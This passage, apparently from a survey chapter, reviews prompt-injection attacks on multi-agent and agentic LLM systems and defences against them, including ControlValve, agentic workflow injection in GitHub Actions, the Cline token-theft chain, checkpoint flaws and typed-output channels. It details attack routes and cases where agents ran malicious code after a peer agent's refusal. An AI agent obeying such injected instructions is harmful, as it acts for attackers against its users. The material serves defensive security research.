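The same models often resisted when the experimenters asked for the harmful action openly. GPT-4o refused 72% of direct requests to run the malicious code and never carried one out. Earlier styles of injected instruction succeeded only 0% or 1% of the time. Triedman and colleagues therefore describe hijacking as distinct from indirect prompt injection. It is still prompt injection in the wider sense of the term, because untrusted content makes the system act for the attacker. The low rates for older attacks mainly show that a defence can do well against familiar attack text and still fail against attacks that are better disguised.

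They attribute the high success rates to the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. Here the file-reading agent passes on the attacker's false report, and the orchestrator trusts the report because it came from one of its own agents. When the request reaches the agent that runs code, it looks like an instruction from the orchestrator.

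One agent's refusal did not always stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. The code-running agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator, which chose the next step, never received the warnings and ordered the code to run.

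The round-robin results matter most for workflow control, because no model chooses the next agent in that setup. The attack still succeeded in 60% to 100% of runs, probably because the fixed order includes the agent that runs code. The attacker doesn't need to change the order, only to get the right code into the messages before that agent's turn.

Running the agents in a container, an environment isolated from the user's machine, limits some damage but does not protect private data the agents keep inside it. On Crew AI with GPT-4o in every role, attacks that built a profile of the user and sent it out succeeded in 27% of runs when delivered through a web page and 37% when delivered through a local file. The remote-control attack succeeded more often (62% and 68%), probably because it required fewer steps from the agents.

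### ControlValve

If a user only wants to read a file, the system has no reason to run code. ControlValve, a defence the same research group proposed later in 2025, uses this idea to restrict the agents separately for each request.

Before any agent reads untrusted content, a model looks at the user's request and the available agents, then writes a graph of the agent calls the task may need. It attaches to each edge a plain-language rule for when that call is acceptable. The graph is protected because the model writes it before seeing any of the attacker's text.

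During the run, the orchestrator may still propose any call it likes. Code first checks whether the graph contains an edge from the current agent to the proposed one, and blocks the call if it does not. If the edge exists, a model then judges whether the call satisfies the rule. A call goes ahead only if it passes both checks:

allowed(a → b) = [(a → b) is in the graph] and [the model judges that the rule for (a → b) holds]

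If a user asks to see the contents of a file, a sensible graph would contain the file-reading agent and no edge to the agent that runs code. The hijacking attack then fails, however convincing the false error message is, because the check is done in code and does not depend on the message.

Suppose the user asks the system to read a project's instructions and run its tests. The graph must include an edge to the agent that runs code, so the first check lets the attacker's call through and only the rule can block it. A rule that allows running code "when the task requires it" would probably let the call through too, because the attacker makes that claim in the false error report. The rule would block the attacker's file if it allowed only the test script already in the user's project folder, provided the attacker cannot change that script.

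The ControlValve paper acknowledges that the generated rules can be too loose. The model writing them has to anticipate what a normal run will need, often before anyone knows what the files contain. Narrow rules may block legitimate work, but rules that allow for unexpected needs can let an attacker disguise a malicious action as one of them. The judging model is also less dependable than the graph check because it must examine the proposed call and its context, both of which may contain text that the attacker influenced.

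ControlValve can do more than AgentDojo's tool filter because it restricts the order of calls as well as which agents can be called, and its rules can reject some misuse of an agent that the task needs. However, if an attack needs the same sequence of agents as the user's task, the graph gives no protection and the rules have to block the attack.

### Giving each robot its own model call

Another approach is to reduce what the agents share. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested this on simulated household robots. Its system, LLaMAR, uses one model call to plan subtasks, another to choose actions, and a third to check progress. By default, the call that chooses actions contains every robot's observations and returns an action for each robot.

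In the main comparison, two robots called Alice and Bob had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in a fridge. The experimenters tried to get the robots to break a mug and an egg instead. They added an attack to Alice's observations, but not Bob's, as if she had read it on a notice in the kitchen. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini controlled the robots, and each condition had five runs of at most 30 steps.

| | One shared call | Separate calls |
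|---|---|---|
| Runs in which Bob took a harmful action | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Average share of the attacker's two goals achieved | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Alice's harmful actions per run | 0.8 | 4.4 |
| Average share of food put in the fridge | 0.80 | 0.60 |

With the shared call, the model often assigned Bob to break the objects and kept Alice working on the food. Separate calls kept the attack text out of Bob's observations, but Alice still read it and obeyed. The robots broke five of the ten target objects across the five runs with separate calls, compared with nine with the shared call. When the experimenters put the attack in both robots' observations, Bob took a harmful action in every run, whether the calls were shared or separate.

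With only five runs per condition, the result could be chance. If separate calls made no difference, all three runs in which Bob misbehaved would still fall in the shared group about one time in twelve. An earlier batch under the same shared condition gives stronger evidence, because Bob misbehaved in all five of its runs. Pooling the batches gives eight of ten runs with the shared call and none of five without it, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. A separate-call test with three robots also found no spread to the two whose observations were clean. The evidence supports a real reduction in spread, at least for this model and this kitchen.

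Nagaraja and colleagues also found that attacks spread from Alice to Bob but never from Bob to Alice, and they recommend placing agents that read untrusted content last in a shared prompt. They suggest that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reaches the attack in Bob's observations. This is doubtful because a language model processes the whole prompt before writing any of its answer. Developers should be cautious about relying on the order until someone reproduces the effect on other models.

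Even with separate calls, the robots shared a subtask list and a memory. In three of the five runs, the planning call read Alice's observations and added harmful subtasks to the list Bob received. Bob ignored them and followed the user's original request, which was also in his prompt. The experimenters then tried 12 rewritten attacks, and the first 11 did not get Bob to break anything.

The twelfth presented the harmful act as a way of protecting the food that Bob was moving. It entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's written reasoning in four, but Bob acted on it only once, after finishing his own task. Giving each robot its own memory might stop such text from reaching Bob this way, but Nagaraja and colleagues did not test that, and it would also stop the robots from sharing useful information about the room. Ending a robot's run as soon as it finishes its task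 would be a simpler change and would have prevented Bob's one harmful action.

### Flaws in the software that stores the state

The attacks so far have worked through the models, with the orchestration software running as written. That software can also have security flaws. LangGraph can save checkpoints, which are copies of a run's state, so that a run can stop and resume later, for instance after a person has approved a payment. To resume, the software reads the saved bytes and rebuilds the program's objects. If it will rebuild any object the bytes describe, someone who controls the bytes may be able to make it run code.

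*GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025), a public GitHub security advisory, describes a serious flaw of this kind in LangGraph. When the usual storage format failed on certain malformed text, the software fell back to an older one, which could run an attacker's code when the checkpoint was next loaded. An attacker could exploit this without access to the database if the application saved untrusted data into a checkpoint under the default settings. The malicious data in the advisory's demonstration is a structured object, not ordinary prose, so an email would probably not suffice unless some step turned its contents into such an object. Version 3.0 of the checkpoint library fixed the flaw.

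Two later advisories describe a narrower problem that attackers can exploit only if they can already change the stored checkpoints. GitHub's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) covers the usual storage format, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) covers JSON. The maintainers knew of no real attacks using either flaw, and point out that anyone with this access has usually already caused a serious incident. But the flaws could let an attacker who can change data also run code inside the application, where passwords and cloud credentials may be available.

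For the first of these, LangGraph added a strict mode that rebuilds only approved types of object. Developers have to switch it on as well as install the update. Otherwise, the software logs a warning about an unfamiliar type and rebuilds the object anyway.

An attacker might get access to the store through another flaw. GitLab's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) describes SQL injection in LangGraph's storage component for SQLite, a small database system. Anyone who controlled the names of the fields used to filter saved runs could run their own database queries. If such a query could change a checkpoint, it would give the attacker the access needed to exploit the two 2026 flaws.

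Altered checkpoints are dangerous even if the attacker cannot run code. A state machine uses δ to compute the next state from the current state s and the history h, so its guarantee depends on s and h being a true record of what happened. If an attacker replaces the values stored in a checkpoint with s* and h*, the software correctly computes δ(s*, h*) from false information. The attacker can set a field to "approved", or mark the run as waiting at the payment step even though no edge leads there from where the run really stopped. Strict mode would not prevent this, because "approved" is ordinary text, not an unusual object.

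The graph gives even less protection if the attacker can run code. That code runs in the same process as the orchestrator, with the same access to tools and credentials, so it can call a tool directly without following any edge. It could also bypass a policy check inside that process.

The March 2026 advisory tells developers to restrict who can write to checkpoint stores and to treat them as integrity-sensitive. The application could also sign each checkpoint with a secret key kept outside the store, and load only those whose signatures match. An attacker could still restore an old but genuine checkpoint, such as one saved just before a payment, and cause the payment to be made twice. To prevent that, the payment service needs its own record of the payments it has already made.

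## Agents inside fixed build pipelines on GitHub

GitHub hosts software projects, each in its own repository. On a public project, anyone with an account can open an issue, which is a post that reports a fault or asks for a feature, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Projects use GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, to test changes and publish releases, and many have added a language model as one of the steps. These pipelines are a good test of fixed workflows because outsiders write much of the text the model reads but cannot edit the file that sets the order of steps.

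### How an Actions file controls a run

A workflow file names the events that start a run, such as someone opening an issue. It also lists one or more jobs, each with its steps in order. A step either runs commands written by the maintainers (the people in charge of the project) or calls an action, a published, reusable program. One job can wait for another and use its results, and a condition can skip a job or a step. These conditions work like the guards of a state machine.

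The workflow file can also limit the permissions of the temporary access token that GitHub gives each job. For example, it can let the token read code and comment on issues but not change code. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, examined 24,436 workflow files in public repositories and found that only 33% declared permissions.

Sorting issues is a typical task for a model step. When someone opens an issue, the first job puts its title and body into a prompt and asks the model to choose labels, such as "bug". A second job runs a script that attaches those labels to the issue. OpenAI used a workflow like this for Codex, its coding agent. Some actions only send a prompt to a model and return its text. Others are agentic, meaning the model also has tools and may edit files, post comments or run shell commands.

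### Two routes from an issue to harm

In May 2026, Wang, Hou and colleagues named the flaw that such steps can create "agentic workflow injection" in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. An outsider's text from a GitHub event enters a model's prompt or other input, then influences the agent or a later step that acts with the workflow's authority. The attacker can open issues, submit pull requests and write comments, but cannot change workflow files, settings, protected branches or stored secrets.

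The first route, prompt-to-agent, uses the model's tools. If the issue sorter has a shell, text in an issue can cause the model to run a command unrelated to labeling.

In the second route, prompt-to-script, the attacker needs only to influence the model's output, because a later script acts on it as trusted input. One of Google's example workflows used a model to sort several issues at once and return a list of issue numbers with labels. The workflow checked that the labels were valid but not that the numbers belonged to issues in that batch. Text in one issue could therefore change the labels on a different issue or pull request. Google fixed the example after Wang and colleagues reported it.

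A template that GitHub published had a more serious flaw. It asked a model to summarise each new issue and then posted the summary as a comment. The model had no tools, but the workflow inserted the summary into a shell command before the shell read that command. A quotation mark in the summary could end the comment text early, and the shell would treat the rest of the summary as commands.

GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the summary as a variable, which the shell treats as data. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection in the same way. An attacker can still make the model write a false summary, but the shell no longer runs any part of it.

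### How the detector follows data

Wang and colleagues built TaintAWI, a program that looks for both routes by reading workflow files without running them. It uses taint analysis, which follows untrusted data from one place to the next, as in the fault-report example.

TaintAWI first marks everything an outsider can write, including issue titles and bodies, comments, branch names and messages attached to code changes. It then builds a graph of how values pass between variables, scripts, steps and jobs. If marked data enters a model's prompt, it marks all of that model's outputs too. Let τ(x) mean that an outsider can influence x, and x ⇝ y that data can flow from x to y. For a model step A with prompt p and output o, the program looks for:

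- prompt-to-agent: τ(p), and A has tools
- prompt-to-script: τ(p), and o ⇝ w, where w is a sensitive operation such as editing an issue or uploading code

Finally, it discards any path that outsiders cannot reach, such as those in workflows that run only for maintainers. A prompt instruction to ignore injected instructions does not count as a guard, because the same model has to interpret it.

The program needs information on which inputs of each action are prompts and which outputs come from a model. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract this from the documentation of 1,033 actions, and its answers matched their own on 95.9% of the fields in a sample of 100 actions. Only 21 of the 1,033 actions let a developer control who may trigger the model.

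### What the study found

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Workflows examined | 13,392 |
| Workflows with a path from an outsider's text | 881 |
| Of these, blocked by an effective guard | 362 |
| Reported as flawed | 519 |
| Confirmed by manual review | 496 |
| False alarms | 23 |

The workflows came from 10,792 repositories, and about one in 27 had a confirmed flaw. Of the 496 flaws, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers reviewed their own program's reports and judged 95.6% of them correct. They did not measure how often a model would obey an attacker. They prioritised 187 of the previously unknown flaws for disclosure. Maintainers sent 26 responses and accepted or fixed 24 cases, which provides some outside confirmation.

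To look for flaws that TaintAWI had missed, Wang and colleagues sampled 400 alerts that only other tools had raised, 100 from each of four scanners. Thirteen were real flaws. At that rate, the roughly 5,800 such alerts would include about 190 missed flaws, or fewer once duplicates between the scanners are removed. The sample is probably little help in estimating how many prompt-to-script flaws TaintAWI missed, because the other scanners do not follow data through a model. The best of those scanners found 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws, all on the prompt-to-agent route.

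The prompt-to-script route appeared in 419 cases and the prompt-to-agent route in 103, and 26 cases had both. In 393 cases (79%), the attacker could do harm only through the model's output, so removing the model's tools would not have fixed them. The possible damage varies widely. In 391 cases the attacker could change something on GitHub, often just a label or comment, while 307 cases involved running shell commands or other tools. Many cases involved both.

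Default settings seem to matter a great deal. Anthropic's action for Claude Code appeared in 5,212 workflows but was involved in only 13 of the confirmed flaws. GitHub's action for calling a model, `ai-inference`, appeared in 795 workflows and was involved in 393 of the flaws. Anthropic's action blocks people without write access to the project unless the developer allows them, while GitHub's has no such check. That probably explains much of the difference, but copying also contributed, since 93 of the reported workflows reused GitHub's faulty summary template.

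An issue sorter is supposed to handle posts from strangers, though, so if a check stops strangers from triggering the model, a maintainer has to approve each run. Wang and colleagues also recommend restricting model outputs to fixed types, such as a list of approved labels. They also suggest giving the model only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the attacker's words out of the developer's instructions, but the model still reads them, so it's doubtful how much protection this adds.

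### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that developers run in their editors or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read and responded to new issues. According to the project's own *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, and the model had a shell tool. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the prompt.

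The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan (2026), in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could get from an issue title to the project's releases:

1. The title tells the model to install a software package. Installing the package runs a script inside it, which gives the attacker control of the job. In Khan's tests on a copy of the project, Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time.
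2. The attacker's code fills the project's cache, a store of files that workflows reuse to save time. Once the cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest, and the attacker puts altered files in their place.
3. The nightly release job loads the altered files, and the attacker's code runs there too. This job holds the tokens for publishing Cline.
4. The attacker uses a stolen token to publish a new version.

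Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February after several messages went unanswered. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. But the maintainers deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install the command-line version, so the exposed one kept working.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish Cline 2.3.0, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on developers' machines. The version remained available for about eight hours, and the security firm StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Rizwan, OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of Cline's program was unchanged. The harm was therefore small, but someone could have used the same token to publish malware.

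Khan thought the issue sorter was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. Bargury used an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity and recovered an issue from 28 January whose title used the same method (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An unknown person had apparently copied it from Khan's public test repository. The scripts the attack downloaded no longer exist, so the later steps are partly inferred. They fit the suspicious failures Khan had noticed in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February.

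The issue sorter's GitHub token was already restricted to reading code and writing to issues, so it could not change code. This did not stop the attack, because the attacker used the shell tool and did not need the token to change anything. Khan advised removing the shell tool and the tools for writing files, leaving the model able only to read files and make the GitHub calls that sorting requires. This would have blocked the first step of the attack, since the model could not have installed the package. An attacker could still have made the model post a misleading reply.

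The attack would have stopped at its third step if the release job had not loaded the shared cache. Cline has since removed its AI workflows for issues, stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens.

Every step in this attack ran in order. The issue sorter and the release job each followed their own workflow file, but their shared cache let an attacker in one reach the other. A developer tracing untrusted data therefore has to include any storage that separate workflows share. TaintAWI's rules match the first step of the attack, but Wang and colleagues leave ordinary cache poisoning out of scope, so a TaintAWI report with no findings would not rule out the later steps.

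### A control plane for coding agents

In June 2026, Madatha, who works at Happiest Minds Technologies, proposed enforcing limits on coding agents with ordinary code. The system, Rel(AI)Build, is a control plane, a layer of software that governs agents such as Claude Code without replacing them. It has four main kinds of check:

- Each file that defines an agent must match a stored fingerprint, or installation stops.
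- Each agent belongs to a permission tier. If a read-only agent's definition lists a shell tool, the system refuses to install it.
- In Claude Code and Cursor, a filter compares each shell command with patterns from past attacks before the command runs.
- A state machine controls the phases of a project. A phase cannot start before the previous one has ended, and a phase in which agents changed files cannot end without a clean security scan. People must approve the work at four points, and they take over after three failed attempts at automatic repair.

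In the read-only tier, Cline's issue sorter would have had no shell, however convincing the issue title was. The command filter is weaker, because an attacker can look for a command that no pattern covers. Its patterns do cover installing software from an arbitrary saved version of a project, which is close to what the Cline attacker did.

To test the system, Madatha planted 10 altered files, 15 agent definitions with tools they should not have, and 20 forbidden commands or file paths. The checks caught all 45, but nobody tried to get around them. Madatha stresses that the result shows only that hand-written detectors recognise inputs designed to trigger them, not how well the system works in practice.

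The paper also states, "Prompt injection is not solved." A malicious instruction that resembles a legitimate project requirement may pass the automated checks, leaving a human reviewer to catch it. The system relies on the agent to report its own edits in order to record which files belong to which requirement. If injected text makes the agent skip this report, the system can flag the edit later but cannot prevent it. Some coding tools also do not enforce the permissions declared in an agent's definition.

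### Injection through error messages

An attacker may also control a service that the agent is testing. In *CARI* (October 2026), Fu, Wu and colleagues studied coding agents that had to fix a failing test in a small to-do application. The attacker controlled the application's server and put instructions in its error messages, for example to install a package or send a secret key somewhere. These messages resemble the false error reports that Triedman and colleagues used against multi-agent systems.

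Fu and colleagues tested ten attacks on five models in four programming languages, with 15 trials of each combination. The attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials (94.8%). To see how much the location of the text mattered, they placed identical instructions in three places, and made sure the model read them each time:

| Where the model read the text | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
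| A document in the project | 8.9% | 2.2% |
| A log of the failure | 35.6% | 57.8% |
| A live error message | 93.3% | 97.8% |

A test that puts attack text only in documents could therefore make an agent look much safer than it is. TaintAWI would probably miss this route too, because it tracks outsiders' text from GitHub events, not from a live service's replies.

The main trials used a simple research agent. The attacks succeeded less often when the same models ran inside full products, in 61.3% of trials on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Three of the attacks had success rates of only 0% to 13.3% on these products, but the rates rose to between 33.3% and 73.3% after the experimenters replaced explicit commands with vaguer diagnostic language. So some of the products' apparent resistance depended on how the attacks were worded.

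These were free-running agents, so the figures do not measure what a fixed pipeline would do. All the trials also used one small application, and Fu and colleagues do not expect the same rates in real projects. Workflow control would have helped against one of the attacks, in which the server returned an error message with instructions to retry up to 100 times. Successful attacks used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task. The research agent had no limit on steps. A cap in code, such as Madatha's limit of three repair attempts, would have ended the loop early regardless of the error message.

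Instructions in the prompt were a poor substitute for limits in code. When the prompt included a general warning about unsafe error messages, attacks still succeeded in 94.7% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A strict list of forbidden actions reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of comparable legitimate requests. Installing a package can be part of the developer's task or an attack, and a list of forbidden actions treats both the same way. Fu and colleagues suggest tracking which component requested an action and whether it has authority over the files or credentials involved, but they have not tested such a system.

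## One booking request under several designs

A build pipeline runs the same steps for every issue, so its maintainers can write the workflow once. A personal assistant also gets requests that nobody has prepared for, and the steps for those have to be decided each time. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (Geambasu, Raykova and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling the request "Book the Airbnb hotel that Bob recommended in his recent email."

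To carry out the request, an agent has to spend money based on the contents of an email. Anyone can send the user an email, so the property and the dates come from untrusted content even when there is no attack. An attacker might want the agent to do something unrelated, such as forwarding the inbox, or might only want it to pay for a stay at the attacker's own property.

### An agent that chooses its own steps

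In the simplest version, the model has access to the inbox, a booking tool and every other tool the user has connected. It searches for Bob's email, reads what it finds, picks out the property and dates, and calls the booking tool. It may pick the wrong Bob or confuse the dates in a long thread even if nobody is attacking it. If a hostile email turns up in the search, its text can make the model:

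- forward the inbox or other private data
- book a different property
- use any other connected tool, for example to transfer money or delete files

The email does not have to come from Bob. It only has to be among the messages the model reads.

### A script written on the spot

In the next version, a model writes a short program from the user's request before it reads any email. The sample script in the paper has three steps:

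1. Search the inbox for messages from Bob that mention Airbnb.
2. Ask a model to read the result and return only a listing number, a check-in date and a check-out date.
3. Pass those three values to Airbnb's booking tool.

The script contains no call that forwards mail or deletes files, so a hostile email cannot make it do either. But the email can set all three values in the booking. The attacker needs a message that the search will return, which could come from Bob's hacked account or from a stranger using the name Bob. The message does not have to contain an instruction to the model. A plausible recommendation of the attacker's own flat would work even if the model performed its task correctly.

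The script is also too rigid to handle an email from Bob that links to a shared document with the booking details, because it has no step that opens the document. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls a task data independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the stored data contain. The booking is not data independent if Bob might have put the details anywhere. A script with access to all the user's documents would handle more cases, but it would also expose more data to an attacker.

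### A button beside the email

For the third version, Geambasu and colleagues imagine what a team of engineers might design if they had time. Whenever an email arrives, a model judges whether it recommends somewhere to stay. If so, another model call extracts the location, dates and web address. Ordinary code checks that the address belongs to an approved booking site, and the email program then displays a "Book this Recommendation" button, much as Gmail offers "Add to Calendar". The agent books only if the user clicks. (The pseudocode tests the wrong condition and would extract details only from emails that are not recommendations. The text makes the intention clear, and an ordinary test would expose the mistake.)

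In this design the models that read email have no tools, and the agent no longer searches the inbox for the right message because the user has already found it. A hostile email can still:

- get a button that it should not have
- make the model extract the wrong dates or a different property
- advertise the attacker's own property on an approved site

The last of these is the most serious. Airbnb may be a trusted site, but its hosts are strangers, and the code checks the site but not the listing. In the pseudocode, a click sends the extracted details straight to the booking tool. The user would be safer if the click opened a page showing the property, dates and total price from the booking site, and payment required a second click.

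Users also lose some convenience, because they have to find Bob's email themselves and the button works only for approved sites. Geambasu and colleagues do not claim that this is the right design, and they note that an inbox could fill up with such buttons.

### The case for engineered workflows

The argument for engineering starts with a point the paper credits to Adria Gascon, that an attacker can spend weeks testing and revising an attack while an agent that improvises has seconds to plan its defence. A more capable model would still have only seconds to plan and no chance to test the result. Twenty years ago, crashes and SQL injection were constant worries in ordinary software, and developers brought them under control with careful design, testing, staged releases and better frameworks. Geambasu and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from this kind of process rather than from any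 one brilliant component.

For the booking button, a planner working quickly from the user's words would probably search the inbox, because the words suggest it. Someone who took the extra time to ask how the request could go wrong might see that the search is the dangerous part and remove it. Engineering can also catch problems that don't come from hostile text, such as insecure code written by a planner that has read only trusted input, or a request that the user doesn't realize is unsafe.

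Weeks of engineering would be absurd for one hotel booking. The proposed solution is a shared store of workflows. A team of coding agents, with human experts reviewing its work where useful, designs a workflow, attacks it and releases it in stages. The user's own agent then matches each request to a workflow in the store. The one built for Bob's email could also serve someone who wants to book a hotel that Alice recommended over WhatsApp. If a workflow costs C to engineer and r to run, and n requests use it, each request costs

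C/n + r

so that $500 of engineering adds five cents to each of 10,000 bookings.

The paper presents all this as a vision. It depends on two hypotheses: that automated engineering can produce workflows more secure and reliable than improvised ones, and that enough people will reuse them to cover the cost. The paper tests neither hypothesis and contains no working store, attack results or measurements of reuse.

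The two hypotheses are also in tension, as Geambasu and colleagues recognise, because a workflow that serves more requests has to permit more. One that accepts recommendations from any messaging app for any booking site gives an attacker more ways in. Joining several workflows makes them more useful, but the combination may be untested. If no workflow fits and the user can't wait, one version of the design lets the agent improvise. The workflow store is also a target, since an attacker who gets a backdoored workflow into it could reach every user whose request matches, much as the altered Cline release reached thousands of developers.

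The argument seems stronger for design than for testing. Automated testers can only try attacks they can generate or look up, so a workflow that passes may still fail against a new attack. The booking button's strongest protection comes from its structure, in which the models that read email have no tools and payment requires a click. A developer who knew to build it that way would have that protection before running any tests.

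### Six patterns applied to the request

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such structures, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. The paper works through ten example applications but reports no attack experiments. For its own booking assistant, it suggests two of the six, dual LLM and code-then-execute, but all of them can be tried on Bob's recommendation.

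The action selector is the most restrictive design. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results. For example, a developer could provide an action that displays any links to booking sites in one contact's emails, and the model would only fill in "Bob". Emails can't inject instructions into the model because it never reads them. The user might still follow a link from someone posing as Bob. The design also loses most of the benefit of a language model, since simple code can find a link but can't work out which weekend Bob meant by "the one after Easter".

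With plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Here the list would be a search of Bob's emails followed by a booking, with the booking details left blank until the model has read the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes this as a form of control-flow integrity. An email cannot add a step that forwards the inbox, but it can still change what goes into the booking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a hotel description containing an instruction to put the user's data in the comments field, which would leak the data through a call that the plan allows.

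The protection a plan gives also depends on what carries out each step. Del Rosario and colleagues allow a step to be run by fixed code or by a second agent that chooses its own tool calls. A malicious email could make such an agent misuse any tool it has during that step, so they recommend giving each step only the tool it needs. Like the booking script, the pattern is rigid. Some systems therefore revise the plan midway, but a planner that reads Bob's email to do so is exposed to any instructions injected in it.

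In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model call without tools reads each of Bob's emails and answers whether it recommends a place to stay. Code or another model then works with the answers. A hostile email can get a "yes" for itself, but it can't change the answer about Bob's real recommendation, because the call that reads the real one never sees the hostile one. If the code picks the most recent "yes", however, the attacker's email will be chosen if it arrives last. The separation also makes honest messages harder to handle, because if Bob corrects the dates in a second email, no single call sees both. The booking button resembles this pattern, with the user making the final choice.

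Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the dual LLM design, calling the model that plans and has tools "privileged" and the one that reads untrusted content "quarantined". Ordinary software called the controller passes information between them and stores text under variable names. The booking would go like this:

1. The privileged model asks for Bob's email, and the controller stores it as `$EMAIL`.
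2. The privileged model asks for the listing and dates in `$EMAIL`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answers as `$LISTING` and `$DATES`.
3. The privileged model calls the booking tool with `$LISTING` and `$DATES`, and the controller replaces the names with the stored values.

Because the privileged model sees only the names, it can keep choosing steps during the run without reading any of the attacker's text. However, the quarantined model may have stored the attacker's listing in `$LISTING`, and the privileged model can't notice that the listing is in the wrong city. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) acknowledges this flaw, which Google DeepMind researchers had illustrated with an agent that emails a document to an address it finds in meeting notes. When he proposed this design, Willison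 called it "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets text through to the privileged model would undo the protection.

In code-then-execute, the model writes a whole program, like the booking script above, before any untrusted text arrives. The program can include loops, branches and checks, such as a refusal to pay more than $200 a night, and someone can inspect it before it runs. A hostile email cannot rewrite the program but can supply any value that the checks accept. The model has to guess what form Bob's email will take, and a wrong guess may mean no booking. CaMeL uses this pattern and adds checks on where each value came from.

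Context minimisation addresses attacks that arrive in the request itself. Suppose the user pastes in a paragraph from a travel website, and the paragraph contains hidden instructions. The agent turns the request into a search for Bob's email, then removes the request from the model's input before the model writes its reply. The pasted text can no longer put a malicious link in the reply, though it can still distort the search. The pattern does not protect against instructions in Bob's email. The reply also cannot reflect anything the search left out, such as the user's wish for a quiet street.

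Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, which would help against many attacks. But with every pattern except the action selector, a hostile email can still influence which property the agent pays for, because the user asked for whatever Bob recommended and that recommendation appears only in an email. Under a strict reading of their principle, the agent could not complete the booking without a person's approval.

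### Typed outputs as a narrow channel

Several of these patterns let a model that has read hostile text pass a result to a later step. If the result is free text, it may contain a new injection for the next model to follow. Willison made an exception for answers from a fixed set of categories, because code can check that the answer belongs to the set.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this exception into a general method. The quarantined model may send the privileged model only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer has written. Software enforces the format, so the quarantined model cannot send a sentence even if an attacker controls it completely.

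The width of such a channel is easy to calculate. A value with N possible settings can carry at most log₂ N bits:

| What the quarantined model returns | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of eight labels | 8 | 3 bits |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| One of a million listing numbers | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| 200 characters of text, from 100 symbols | 100²⁰⁰ | 1,329 bits |

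*Quantification of integrity* (2014) defines *contamination* as the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs. It adds up over repeated answers, so ten yes-or-no answers can carry ten bits. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a message. Strictly formatted text can carry more than a short answer but less than free text. For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest passing on only formal descriptions of outside code, with method names of at most 30 characters. If a name can use letters, digits and underscores, it can carry about 179 bits, enough for a few words run together. They consider it unlikely, but not impossible, that an injection would survive.

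Jacob and colleagues tested typed outputs on three agents, each with and without the defence:

| Agent | Tasks completed, without → with | Attack success, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents showed no measurable loss in performance, because their tasks needed only a few numbers or time slots. The bug-fixing agent had to work from a bug category, file numbers and line numbers instead of the written report, and it fixed about a third fewer bugs because it lacked the report's description of the problem.

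The zeros are weaker evidence of protection than they seem. The attack on the bug-fixing agent asked it to create an extra file, and a list of line numbers cannot convey that request. The tests did not include attacks designed to produce false values in the correct format, such as the line numbers of working code. Jacob and colleagues do not count such deception as prompt injection, and they say their method does not prevent it.

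The shopping agent has some protection against false values. The quarantined model turns each review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the agent uses the median of each score across the reviews. One hostile review among many can barely move a median, but an attacker who writes more than half of the reviews can set it to any score in that range.

### How a few bits can redirect a payment

A narrow channel limits how many outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not how harmful they are. The worst possible loss depends on the most harmful choice left open, as with the refund agent's permitted sequences. A single bit that means "pay" or "do not pay" can release $40 or $40,000, depending on the payment the code attaches to it.

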